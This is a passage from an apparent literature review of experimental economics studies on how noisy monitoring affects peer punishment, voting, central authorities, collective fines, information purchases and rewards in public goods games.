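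A rough calculation shows how fines can raise contributions and still lose money. In Bonn, each point cost the group four tokens. A point given to a free-rider raised that player's contribution by 0.7 tokens in the next round, which gained the group about 0.4 tokens after subtracting what the player gave up. The increase would have to last about nine rounds to cover the cost of the fine, in a game of ten. Contributions themselves keep rising as long as fewer than about 60 percent of points hit cooperators. In Sydney the limit was about 28 percent for regular fines, because contributors there reacted more strongly than free-riders. With strong fines, contributors who received points barely reduced their cooperation, and free-riders responded about twice as much as they did to regular fines, which helps to explain why contributions held up despite the errors.

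These estimates miss the effect of the threat of a fine, which may keep players contributing even if they are never fined. Fines were also not assigned at random, except for the false alarms. Players who give nothing have more room to increase their contributions and also attract more punishment points, so part of the apparent effect of a fine on free-riders may be a rebound that would have happened anyway.

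### Noise without fines

When players could not fine one another, errors in the reports made little difference. In Bonn, contributions were 8.8 tokens when reports were 50 percent accurate and 9.2 when they were accurate (p = 0.807). In Sydney, contributions were 4.0 and 5.6 tokens, and net payoffs were 22.0 and 22.8 (p = 0.511 for both comparisons).

These results offer limited reassurance about groups that can respond only by withholding contributions, because the groups studied had little cooperation to lose. Everyone knew when the game would end, contributions were low with or without noise, and in Sydney most groups without fines drifted towards contributing nothing. In theory, trigger strategies would make false alarms very harmful to such groups, but those strategies need cooperation to begin with. The Bonn players were also protected because they could work out the group's true total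 from their earnings, which people who contribute as long as others do could have used as a guide.

### When the fine itself is uncertain

Errors can also arise after the decision to punish. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, showed players each other's true contributions but sometimes cancelled the fines. The 96 participants played ten rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four, with 1:3 fines. Each round, the group's fines had a 100, 80 or 20 percent chance of taking effect, depending on the condition. When they did not, nobody paid for them and the targets never learned of them.

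When fines took effect 80 percent of the time, contributions rose along nearly the same path as under certain enforcement. At 20 percent, they declined from the second round on. Simple deterrence predicts this. A free-rider gained 12 tokens, and Sousa's rules limited the loss from fines to what the target had earned in that round, at most 44 tokens. At 20 percent, the expected loss was therefore at most 8.8 tokens, so no fine could deter a player who cared only about money. At 80 percent, a fine of 15 tokens was enough.

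In most of the middle rounds, players in the 20 percent condition assigned more points to low contributors than players in the other conditions did. Each fine that failed to take effect also made later fines larger, which Sousa interprets as accumulated anger. Players kept punishing despite the unreliable enforcement, but very little of the punishment took effect. An earlier experiment by Walker and Halloran (2004) found no significant effect of uncertain enforcement, but its groups played only once, so this kind of anger had no time to build up.

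Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, carried out every fine but randomized its strength. Groups of four played twenty rounds online, with 10 tokens a round, a per-person return of 0.5 and no announced end. In the control condition, each token spent on a fine removed exactly 3 tokens. In the other three, it removed a random amount between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6. The average was always 3, so a player who considered only averages would have treated all four conditions alike.

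Earnings fell from 10.1 tokens a round in the control groups to 5.6 in the groups with the widest range. The share of players who fined somebody in a given round rose from 35 to 53 percent, and average spending on fining people who had given more than the punisher rose from 0.42 to 0.93 tokens. Many players settled on contributing about half of their tokens. In the control groups, 62 percent of players gave 8 tokens or more on average, compared with 31 to 43 percent in the other conditions.

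Salahshour and colleagues attribute most of the damage to antisocial punishment. When they controlled for it, along with other punishment and first-round contributions, the randomness of the fines no longer predicted contributions. They suspect that unpredictable fines feel unfair and provoke spite, but they did not design the experiment to test that. Their main comparison gave p < 0.001, but the trend across 79 groups was less clear (p = 0.064), and the amount of randomness explained only about 3 percent of the differences in earnings.

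A player would have earned 10 tokens a round in a group that never contributed or fined. Players in the control groups earned barely more than this when fines were perfectly predictable, and much less once randomness was added. No groups played without fines, so we can't say what these people would have earned if nobody could punish.

People also need to see that punishment has taken place. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) in which players received accurate reports of contributions but unreliable reports of who had punished whom. They punished more, and their groups earned less.

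### When a low contribution may have an excuse

Players may doubt that a low contributor is a free-rider because of noise, or because she may have had little to give. Bornstein and Weisel (2010), in *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in "Noisy" Social Exchange*, gave players random endowments that changed every round and that the others could not see. A small contribution might then come from a poor cooperator or a rich free-rider. They found that fines became much less effective at enforcing cooperation. Patel, Cartwright and Van Vugt (2010), in *Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity*, introduced only a weak form of this doubt. Players fined one another less than before and could not sustain cooperation.

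Fines fell in that experiment but rose under monitoring noise in Bonn and Sydney. De Geest and Kingsley's *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information* may help explain the difference. Groups of four played for fifty rounds. Everyone knew that two members received 30 tokens each round and two received 10, but only some groups could see who was rich. In the other groups, players arrived at a workable rule. They punished contributions of zero severely, as if they came from a rich member, and mostly left contributions of 10 alone, since a poor member could not give more.

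When endowments were hidden, cooperation stayed stable for the whole game but at a lower level, with average contributions of 9.7 tokens compared with 14.8 when endowments were visible. Rich members exploited the rule. About 65 percent of their contributions were 10 tokens or less, compared with about 25 percent when everyone could see their endowments. As a result, poor members earned 26.2 tokens a round instead of 33.4, while rich members earned about the same in both conditions.

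A player with a hidden endowment can choose to pretend to be a cooperator with a small one, and the others can plan for that. Random errors are not chosen, and they leave no obvious threshold, such as 10 tokens, below which punishment is safe. These differences may explain why groups with hidden endowments held back from punishing while groups with noisy reports did not. But De Geest and Kingsley had only 19 groups, none of them without fines, so they could not establish whether the restrained punishment was worth its cost.

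### Differences between the designs

An error rate of 10 percent did modest damage in Bonn and more in Sydney. We can't tell which feature of the games is responsible, because they differed in the type of error, the privacy of the reports, the number of rounds and players, and whether players could contribute only some of their tokens. Neither team varied the type of error alone, so we don't know whether false alarms or missed defections do more harm. We also don't know how much a public record helps, beyond the hint from contributors who could see that their own records were wrong.

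The strong fines in Sydney have a similar problem, because they both doubled the damage per token spent and removed the limit on losses. Either change could account for their success. A player facing regular fines knew that a round could not cost her more than she earned, apart from what she spent fining others. Without that limit, a few very large fines may frighten people into contributing even if typical fines are moderate.

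Both teams shuffled the players' labels, so players could not wait for a second bad report on the same person and had to act on one report or let it go. Sousa kept labels fixed, but players there always saw the true contributions. Each player also decided alone whether to fine, whereas other experimenters have required several members to agree, as in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017).

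All of these groups had three or four members. In larger groups, at least one false alarm per round is more likely, but more people share the cost of punishing, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger. Apart from the adults from 41 countries whom Salahshour and colleagues recruited online, nearly all the participants were students. Earlier research had found that students in Bonn rarely punish cooperators. If much of the harm from noise comes from additional fines on people who contributed, groups from places where such punishment is common may well lose more than the students in Bonn did.

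## Experiments that change who decides on punishment

Individual fines do harm under noise partly because players act on false reports and partly because some players fine people they know contributed. A group might reduce both problems by not letting each player punish alone. Researchers have tried requiring several members to agree on each fine, and giving the power to fine to one person or a computer. One team let players commit to a penalty before anyone contributed.

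### Requiring several members to agree

Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested agreement with 252 people, mostly students, in Utrecht. Groups of six played the all-or-nothing game with 20 points each and a per-person return of 0.4. Contributing cost a player 12 points, and each player earned 48 if everyone contributed. The computer formed new groups after every round. In half the sessions, each player had a 20 percent chance of seeing any other member's choice wrongly. A contribution could appear as a failure to contribute, or the reverse, and errors occurred independently for each observer.

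After 15 rounds without fines, players could pay 2 points to take 6 from another member. Under the individual rule, every fine took effect. Under the other rules, a fine took effect only if enough members chose the same target, at least two or at least three depending on the rule. A failed attempt cost nothing, and the others never learned of it.

Suppose that three of the other five members punish whenever they see a defection, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistaking a cooperator for a defector. Under the individual rule, a cooperator faces a fine whenever at least one of them makes this mistake, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If all three must agree, that probability falls to 0.2³ = 0.008, but all three notice a real defection only 51 percent of the time. The table gives these probabilities for each rule.

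| Members who must agree | Chance that a cooperator pays a fine | Chance that a defector pays a fine | Cooperator's average loss | Defector's average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 3.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 89.6% | 1.3 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 51.2% | 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

A defector gains 12 points, so with three willing punishers, only the two-member rule deters a player who cares just about money. All the rules deter that player if there are four willing punishers, and none do if there are two. The researchers expected between two and four willing punishers, so they predicted that the two-member rule would produce the most cooperation under noise.

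With accurate reports, agreement worked very well. Compared with the rounds without fines, the individual rule raised the chance that a player cooperated by 42 percentage points, the two-member rule by 71 and the three-member rule by 77. Earnings rose by 2.9, 12.6 and 16.9 points a round. Under noise, the individual rule still raised cooperation by 30 percentage points, but the agreement rules left it about where it had been. All three rules lowered earnings, by 1.7, 2.6 and 1.3 points a round, so the players would have done better without any fines. (Since the rounds without fines always came first, experience with the game may account for part of these changes.)

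The agreement rules failed under noise because players tried to punish less often. When reports were accurate, players were about 50 percentage points more likely to try to punish an apparent defector under the agreement rules than under the individual rule. Under noise, they were 29 points less likely under the two-member rule and 20 points less likely under the three-member rule, though chance could explain the second gap. The researchers had expected noise to have the opposite effect, because needing others to agree lowers a player's risk of punishing an innocent person. Cost cannot explain the reluctance, since failed attempts were free. Perhaps players saw apparent defectors repeatedly go unpunished and concluded that their votes were pointless, but the experiment did not test this.

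Wrongful fines discouraged people less here than in the experiments with individual fines in Bonn and Sydney. Cooperators who were fined became less cooperative when reports were accurate, but not detectably so under noise. The loss therefore came mostly from points wasted on punishing under the individual rule, and mostly from a lack of deterrence under the agreement rules.

### A majority vote on a public record

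Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that voting improved on individual fines, both with and without noise. They again ran their experiment at the University of New South Wales, where 480 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player could contribute 50 points or nothing, and each point contributed returned 0.3 points to every group member, so each player earned 50 points if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did. Everyone saw the same public record. In the noisy version, as in the 2012 experiment, the record showed a contribution as a defection 10 percent of the time but never showed a defection as a contribution.

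In some groups, players fined one another individually, paying 5 points to reduce the target's earnings by 15. In others, a fine needed votes from three of the other four members. If it passed, the target lost 60 points and each of the other four paid 5, however they had voted. These amounts were the same as if all four had fined the target individually. In a third set of groups, the computer picked one of the other members at random for each possible target, and that member's choice counted for all four. Ambrus and Greiner call this "dictator" punishment.

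| Who decides on fines | Records | Contribution (out of 50) | Points lost to fines received | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | accurate | 23.3 | 6.0 | 53.7 |
| Majority | accurate | 36.8 | 2.4 | 65.2 |
| One random member | accurate | 27.6 | 10.6 | 49.6 |
| Each member alone | 10% false alarms | 18.8 | 6.4 | 50.9 |
| Majority | 10% false alarms | 27.6 | 4.4 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 10% false alarms | 21.0 | 10.9 | 45.9 |

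Groups that voted earned more than groups with individual fines, both with accurate records (p < 0.001) and under noise (p = 0.003). Voting groups achieved about 61 percent of the possible gain from cooperation with accurate records, but only 32 percent under noise. No group played without fines, so we don't know whether voting is better than having no fines. Under noise, none of the rules tested in Utrecht did better than having no fines.

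Voting can stop players from fining someone whose record is good, since a player who wants to do so rarely finds two allies, but it cannot correct a false public record, because all four voters see the same mistake. Under noise, contributors with good records lost 2.1 points a round when members fined individually and 0.2 when they voted. Across all contributors, including those with false records, the average loss was 3.4 points under individual fines and 2.0 under voting. About nine in ten contributors had good records, so fines on them made up roughly 1.9 of the 3.4 points, and fines on contributors with false records made up the other 1.5. Under voting, the first part fell to about 0.2 and the second rose slightly, to about 1.8. The fall in fines on good records is clear, but the fall in the total could be chance (p = 0.239).

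Voting did not protect defectors, as players with bad records lost about 8.5 points a round whether punishment was decided by vote or individually. Under noise, players voted against apparent defectors significantly more often than they fined them individually, and even defectors voted to punish other defectors. Players may have been more willing to vote because a decisive vote takes 60 points from the target for 5, while a player fining alone takes only 15 for 5. Voters were also decisive only about one time in ten under noise.

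How contributors responded to a fine also seemed to depend on who imposed it. Individual fines again made them less likely to contribute in the next round, but Ambrus and Greiner detected no such effect after a majority or dictator fine.

### Why agreement worked in Sydney and failed in Utrecht

The two experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Utrecht | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | six members, new each round | five members, fixed for 20 rounds |
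| Reports | private | public |
| Errors | 20%, in both directions | 10%, false alarms only |
| Votes needed | 2 or 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 4 |
| Who pays for a fine | those who voted for it | everyone except the target |
| Fines on apparent cooperators | very rare | common when members fined alone |

In principle, private reports suit voting better than public ones because separate errors tend to cancel out. If all five other members in Utrecht had voted on what they saw, the three-member rule would have punished 94 percent of defectors and only 6 percent of cooperators. But this accuracy requires nearly everyone to vote. With only three willing voters, half of the defectors escape, and the average penalty for defecting falls below the 12 points a defector gains. In Sydney, every voter saw every defection, so three willing voters could impose the 60-point fine each time. Cooperators lost 6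 points on average to false alarms. The difference of 54 points was well above the 35 points a defector gained.

Fixed groups probably helped too. A player in Sydney who voted for a fine would meet the target again in the next round and could benefit from any improvement, whereas in Utrecht the benefit mostly went to groups the voter was not in. Members in Sydney also kept the same identification number throughout, unlike in the 2012 experiment, so voters could distinguish one bad record from a run of them.

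Voting also helps more where people often fine cooperators, and earlier experiments with accurate reports support this. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe an experiment by Casari and Luini (2009) with groups of five, in which requiring two punishers raised cooperation and earnings by blocking fines on cooperators. In an earlier experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, with groups of four, such fines were already rare, and stricter agreement lowered contributions and earnings because many fines on free-riders failed. How often people fine cooperators cannot be the whole explanation, though, since requiring agreement also helped in Utrecht when reports were accurate, and people there rarely fined cooperators.

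The one-player difference in group size seems too small to matter much, though Van Miltenburg and colleagues think it may have contributed, along with the fixed groups, the lower error rate and the accurate reports on defectors. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. We also don't know how many votes a group should require to punish someone. Ambrus and Greiner expect the best number to lie in the middle, because a very low threshold would resemble individual fines and a very high one would let free-riders go unpunished. They note that testing this properly would take larger groups.

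### One person who punishes for everyone

Letting a randomly chosen member decide on fines did not help in Sydney. Under noise, these groups contributed slightly more than groups with individual fines but lost far more to fines. They ended with 45.9 points, less than the 50 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined, though the gap between them and the groups with individual fines could be due to chance (p = 0.177). The chosen member, who had contributions and grudges of her own, could do as much damage as a unanimous group, and nobody could block a fine on a proven contributor.

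Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, gave the power to punish to an outsider instead. Their 240 students in Bonn played 30 rounds in fixed groups of five. Four members could each contribute up to 20 tokens. The fifth, the "authority", could not contribute but received the same return from the pool as the others. In half the groups only the authority could fine, and in the other half only the four contributors could. A punishment point destroyed five tokens in total in both cases. Reports of contributions were public and were accurate 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time. A wrong report showed a different contribution, chosen at random.

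Peers sometimes singled out people who had given more than average, but authorities did not. Even so, contributions were no higher under an authority at any level of accuracy. When reports were fully accurate or only 50 percent accurate, the two systems did not differ significantly in contributions, fines or earnings. At 75 percent, peers fined much more in the first half of the game (p = 0.027) and contributed more in the second half (p = 0.046). The extra fines offset the extra contributions, so total earnings did not differ significantly. Noise lowered contributions in the long run under both systems. When half the reports were wrong, authorities still fined, but their fines had little relation to the reports.

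The result counts against the idea that fines on cooperators are the main reason punishment fails under noise. Authorities almost eliminated deliberate fines on cooperators, but cooperation did not improve. Peers' fines on above-average contributors also did little lasting harm here, because these players cut their contributions by about as much whether or not they had been fined. But the evidence is thin, because each condition had only eight groups, and with accurate reports nearly everyone contributed close to the maximum, which left little room for either system to do better.

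When reports are public, a central punisher has no more information than the peers do. The group's deterrence also depends on that one person's willingness to punish, because nobody else can step in if the punisher is passive.

### Choosing between an authority and peer fines

People may not hand over power at random, and they can leave an authority who abuses it, so *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016) let participants choose their group. Each of its 30 populations had ten "citizens" and one authority. Every four rounds, for 32 rounds, each citizen chose to join a group with an authority, a group with peer fines or a group without fines. Before choosing, citizens saw accurate figures for each group's membership, average contribution and average earnings in all earlier rounds. The multiplier was 1.6 in every group, whatever its size. Reports of individual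 contributions were accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time.

The authority was chosen at random and earned the average of her members' earnings before fines. She paid nothing for fining, and her members shared the cost. She therefore had a financial reason to raise contributions, but her only personal reason to limit fines was that unhappy members could leave.

Each citizen could earn 23 tokens a round if nobody contributed or fined, and 35 if everyone contributed.

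| Reports accurate | Average contribution: no fines | Peer fines | Authority | Average earnings: no fines | Peer fines | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 16.6 | 14.8 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 25.7 |

Most citizens began in the groups without fines, and many then moved. With accurate reports, peer fines became the most popular choice. At 90 percent accuracy, the three options attracted similar numbers, with the authority slightly ahead, although the researchers had predicted that a majority would choose it. At 50 percent, most choices went to the groups without fines.

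Whether people joined an authority depended on how the authority treated contributors. Fining people who had given at least the group average drove citizens out of both peer-punishment and authority groups. When reports were 90 percent accurate, a citizen who contributed everything received 0.48 punishment points a round from peers and 0.27 from an authority. With accurate or nearly accurate reports, authorities fined low contributors close to the minimum needed to deter them, while peers fined more than necessary.

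The researchers then compared two groups of authorities, those who fined people with above-average reports less often than peers did and those who fined them more often. When reports contained errors, the first group attracted more citizens than either alternative by the end of the game. When reports were accurate, even these authorities did not win a majority. There were ten populations at each accuracy level, and only four of the ten at 90 percent had such an authority. The researchers also observed the authorities' behaviour instead of assigning it. The overall difference in popularity between the two groups has a p-value of 0.064.

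Free movement seems to limit the damage that fines can do. When half the reports were wrong, groups with peer fines earned about as much as groups without. In the 2010 Bonn experiment, where players could not leave, fines made groups much poorer at the same level of accuracy. Free movement let people who disliked fines avoid them, but players could also spend at most 3 tokens a round on fining others, compared with 10 in the Bonn experiment. Because people chose their groups, the table does not show how any of the three systems would affect a fixed set of people.

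### Voting for automatic fines

Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups choose between peer fines and central fines, which a computer imposed by a fixed rule, so grudges and leniency could not affect them. Their main experiment had 47 fixed groups of five students in Hangzhou, with all-or-nothing contributions of 20 points and a per-person return of 0.4. Every group played four rounds without fines, four with peer fines and four with central fines. The members then voted four times, each time choosing the system for the next four rounds by majority.

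Each point a player spent on a peer fine took 4 points from the player fined. The central system took 16 points from anyone reported as a defector and cost every member a fixed 3 points a round. Public errors reversed 10 percent of reports, so cooperators could be reported as defectors and defectors as cooperators. On average, a defector lost 14.4 points to central fines and a cooperator lost 1.6. The difference of 12.8 was just above the 12 points that a player gained by defecting, so the central fine still deterred defection. It would have stopped doing so at an error rate above 12.5 percent.

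| Where the errors were | Groups choosing central fines |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | about 50% |
| Peer reports only | over 90% |
| Central reports only | about 30% |
| Both | about 70% |

Groups strongly preferred whichever system had the better information. Noise reduced support for peer fines more than for central fines. The first effect, a rise from about 50 to over 90 percent, is statistically clear (p = 0.01), but the drop to 30 percent and the rise to 70 percent could both be due to chance when the four votes are taken together (p = 0.30 and 0.33). With eleven or twelve groups per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only large shifts.

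Earnings explain part of the preference for central fines, since errors lowered average earnings by about 12 percent under central fines and about 20 percent under peer fines. But groups with errors in peer reports still leaned towards central fines after the researchers controlled for each group's earnings under the two systems. The researchers suggest that people dislike the risk of fining an innocent group member themselves, and that a mistaken fine feels worse from another person than from an impersonal system. Both explanations fit the votes, but the researchers didn't measure either one directly.

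This automatic system has advantages over the authorities in Bonn. A human authority can ignore a bad report or fine a player despite a good one, whereas the computer applied a deterrent penalty every time, and players knew this before they contributed. The preference for central fines in Hangzhou is therefore stronger evidence for a fixed rule than for a central decision-maker.

A fixed rule also allows a clean comparison of the two kinds of error, which the experiments with individual fines did not. If every bad report brings the same fine, a rise in false alarms weakens deterrence exactly as much as an equal rise in missed defections. Consistent with this, Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) in which both errors undermined cooperation to a similar degree, though participants disliked false alarms more when they could choose.

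### Agreeing in advance to punish everyone

A group may know its total contribution even when reports on individual members are very unreliable. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation in groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, players contributed either all or none of their 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every member. Each player received a private report on each other member that was right only 60 percent of the time, but everyone learned the exact total.

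At this accuracy, even firm promises to fine individuals cannot deter defection. Suppose all three other members commit to taking 15 tokens from anyone they see as a defector. A defector loses 27 tokens on average (0.6 × 45) and a cooperator loses 18 (0.4 × 45). Defecting therefore adds 9 tokens in average fines but gains 10. Larger fines would increase the difference between what defectors and cooperators lose, but they would also take more from cooperators.

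A collective fine needs no individual reports. If the total falls short of full contributions, every member loses 15 tokens and pays another 5. Imposing the fine afterwards is unattractive, since whoever imposes it loses 20 tokens too. Some groups could therefore commit beforehand. Before each round, every player said whether they wanted the rule, and the computer applied the answer of one player picked at random. If the rule was in place, the fine was automatic, so a player who expected everyone else to contribute would gain 10 tokens by defecting but lose 20. A player who expected someone else to defect would still do better by defecting too, since the group would be fined anyway. The rule turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which full cooperation and no cooperation are both equilibria.

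Other groups had no fines, peer fines with or without prior commitment, or collective fines that one random member imposed after the event. Contributions and net payoffs were higher where players could commit to a collective fine than where there were no fines or where peers fined after the event. Payoffs held steady over the 50 rounds in groups that could commit to a collective fine and declined in the other two. Duell and colleagues conclude that combining commitment with collective punishment mattered, since neither did as well alone.

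The benefit appeared only when the rule was in force. When the chosen player turned it down, contributions and payoffs resembled those of groups without fines. Groups whose members want the rule are more likely to get it and may be more cooperative anyway, so comparing rounds with and without the rule probably overstates its effect. Comparing conditions avoids this problem.

Collective punishment was expensive in Green and Porter's cartel because an unlucky price could trigger it. In this experiment the total was exact, so noise could never trigger the fine. The experiment shows that groups can punish collectively when the total is reliable and the culprits are unknown, but it does not test collective punishment under a noisy total. The group also pays the fine if even one member fails to contribute. If each member independently contributes 95 percent of the time, a group of four pays the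 fine in 19 percent of rounds, and a group of twenty would pay it in 64 percent.

In the *Online appendix for "Cooperation through collective punishment and participation"*, Duell and colleagues describe an earlier version with a 10 percent error rate, in which eleven groups with ordinary peer fines kept cooperation high. They then lowered accuracy to 60 percent because they wanted to study cases where peer fines fail to sustain cooperation. Their result therefore does not show that collective fines would beat peer fines at the lower error rates used in Bonn and Sydney.

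In six groups, they also tried stronger peer fines at 60 percent accuracy, with 5 tokens removing 30. Contributions rose slightly, and payoffs fell well below those of groups without fines. Players fined in one round tended to be fined again in the next, which the researchers compare to a vendetta. Doubling the damage per token had worked far better in Ambrus and Greiner's 2012 experiment, where errors were much rarer.

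## Experiments that improve information or replace punishment

Votes and authorities change who acts on an inaccurate report, but they don't make the report more accurate. Other experiments have let players buy better reports, or have replaced individual fines with rewards or with penalties for the whole group. A few have let players talk to each other.

### Paying for accurate reports

In the 2010 Bonn experiment, students fined each other based on reports that were wrong half the time. This may be because they didn't much care whom they fined, or because they had no way to learn more. In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) let players pay for more information.

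Their 240 participants, mostly students in Hamburg, played twenty rounds in fixed groups of four. Each received 22 tokens a round and could contribute up to 20, with a per-person return of 0.4 and the usual 1:3 fines. Reports on the others were accurate half the time. Before contributing, a player could pay for one step of improvement, which made the reports she received 75 percent accurate, or two, which made them fully accurate. A step cost 0.2 tokens in half of the groups and 1 token in the rest. At each price, half of the groups also saw, before contributing, what each member had bought. Each of the four conditions had 15 groups.

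The last column below gives earnings after all costs, as a share of the possible gain from cooperation. A score of 0 percent is 22 tokens, which players earn if nobody contributes, fines or buys anything. A score of 100 percent is 34 tokens, which they earn if everyone contributes everything and there are no other costs.

| Price of full accuracy | Others see purchases | Steps bought (0 to 2) | Contribution | Points sent per player per round | Possible gain achieved |
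|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tokens | no | 1.04 | 14.7 | 1.01 | 39% |
| 0.4 tokens | yes | 1.18 | 15.3 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 2 tokens | no | 0.62 | 12.7 | 1.50 | 9% |
| 2 tokens | yes | 0.47 | 9.4 | 0.76 | 17% |

Almost nobody bought just one step, so the averages imply that players bought full accuracy a little more than half the time when it was cheap and between a quarter and a third of the time when it was expensive.

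Nicklisch and colleagues infer from this pattern that many players wanted to avoid fining the wrong person. A player who only wants to deter free-riding as cheaply as possible must set larger fines when her reports are less accurate, and she more often pays to fine people by mistake. In a group with as many enforcers as selfish players, the researchers' formula implies that keeping one selfish player at full contributions costs her about 2.1 tokens a round with 50 percent accuracy, 0.7 with 75 percent and nothing with full accuracy, when the threat alone is enough. The first step in accuracy saves her 1.4 tokens and the second only 0.7, so at a price of 1 token per step she should buy only the first. Real players bought both or neither, which fits a wish to avoid mistaken fines, because for that purpose the second step is worth as much as the first.

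In a given round, 14 percent of players who had not paid for better reports fined somebody, compared with 45 percent of those who had paid. Those who had paid also followed the reports much more closely. When a report showed a contribution ten tokens below the punisher's own, players with unimproved reports spent about 0.1 tokens more on the fine, and players with fully accurate reports spent about 1.9 more. People who already intend to punish have the most reason to buy information, so buying it may not be what led them to punish. Most fines in Hamburg were based on accurate reports, which was not true in Bonn.

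Even players with accurate reports fined people who had contributed more than they did, especially when reports were expensive. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that these groups no longer shared a norm about contributing, so low contributors felt free to retaliate against whoever had probably fined them.

Visible purchases worked as a warning. Before any fines, a player contributed about 1.4 tokens more for each extra step that the other three members bought on average. Groups also fined members less if they had visibly paid for better reports. But checking on others benefits everybody while only the checker pays for it, and players who bought more reports tended to earn less than others in their group.

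The high price of accurate reports reduced players' gains by more than the amount they spent on them. Players in the expensive conditions spent around half a token a round on accuracy, worth 4 or 5 percent of the possible gain, yet achieved roughly 30 percentage points less of that gain than players in the cheap conditions. The rest of the loss came from lower contributions and, where purchases were hidden, from more fines. Kamei and Nesterov found a similar sensitivity to cost in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players could report a partner's choice for others to see. Most players reported when it was free, and cooperation held, but few did when it cost something, and cooperation failed.

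### Penalties and bonuses for the whole group

Groups that know their exact total can do without individual reports. In the experiment by Duell, Mengel and colleagues, such groups did better if they could commit beforehand to fining every member 20 tokens for any shortfall. *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018), an earlier paper on the same design, reports figures showing that the benefit was modest and slow to appear. Each player earned 30 tokens a round if nobody contributed or fined, and 50 if everyone contributed.

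| Condition | Groups | Players contributing, all 50 rounds | Last ten rounds | Net payoff, all 50 rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 8 | 50% | 34% | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Peer fines | 12 | 41% | 29% | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Collective fine, if adopted beforehand | 23 | 61% | 62% | 38.8 | 40.0 |

Over the whole game, groups that could adopt the collective fine earned slightly less than groups without any fines. They were well behind in the first 25 rounds (38.4 against 42.7), when the rule often took tokens from everyone, and pulled ahead only as cooperation broke down in the other groups. The evidence for their lead of 3.2 tokens in the last ten rounds is weak (p < 0.1), because only eight groups played without fines. Their advantage over groups with peer fines at the end of the game is clearer (p = 0.015).

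Groups that adopted the rule may have been more cooperative anyway. Mengel and colleagues addressed this by having the computer follow the preference of one randomly chosen member, so among groups in which, say, two of the four members wanted the rule, chance alone decided which groups got it.

| Members who wanted the rule | Contributing, rule in force | Contributing, rule not in force | Net payoff, rule in force | Net payoff, rule not in force |
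|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |

The rule clearly raised contributions when two or three members wanted it. It raised earnings by a worthwhile amount only when three did, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.120). One missing contribution costs the group 80 tokens in fines, so if members decided independently, each would have to contribute about 87 percent of the time for the group to earn more with the rule than it would from 43 percent contributions without it.

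Timing mattered as much as the collective penalty. When a random member could impose the collective fine after seeing the total, only about 30 percent of players contributed in the last ten rounds, no more than with peer fines. Requiring players to announce peer fines in advance raised contributions to about 50 percent, but the computer then imposed them on every apparent defector, and because 40 percent of reports were wrong, many of those fined were cooperators. Players in that condition kept only 83 percent of their pre-fine earnings, compared with 93 percent under the collective rule.

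Letting groups choose a scheme may also affect how well it works. Mengel and colleagues point to an experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), who imposed a similar scheme on groups. Members received a high wage if the group reached a target and a low wage if it missed. Effort rose at first, then fell to the level of groups without the scheme. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to choice alone, though the vote probably did help members guess what the others would do.

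Withholding a team bonus has the same effect on incentives as a collective fine. These experiments count fines as destroyed value, but if an employer keeps the unpaid bonus, total welfare depends only on contributions. By that measure, the collective rule did much better than no fines in the second half of the game.

### Rewards

A group could also pay cooperators instead of fining defectors. A mistaken report would then deny a cooperator a bonus, which may hurt less than a fine. A bonus paid to a free-rider by mistake destroys nothing.

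*Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared groups without rewards, groups whose members rewarded each other, and groups in which an outside authority gave out the rewards. In a matching design preregistered in the AEA RCT Registry, groups of four play the standard game, and individual reports are accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the session. Every player spends five rounds under each of the three systems, in varying order, and then chooses one for a final five rounds.

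Each player also receives three extra points a round. A point given to someone else adds 3 tokens to that person's earnings, and a point kept is worth 1 token. Under the central system, the authority distributes everyone's points and returns those she doesn't use. She pays nothing for the rewards. She receives her group members' average earnings from the public goods game, so she gains when they contribute more.

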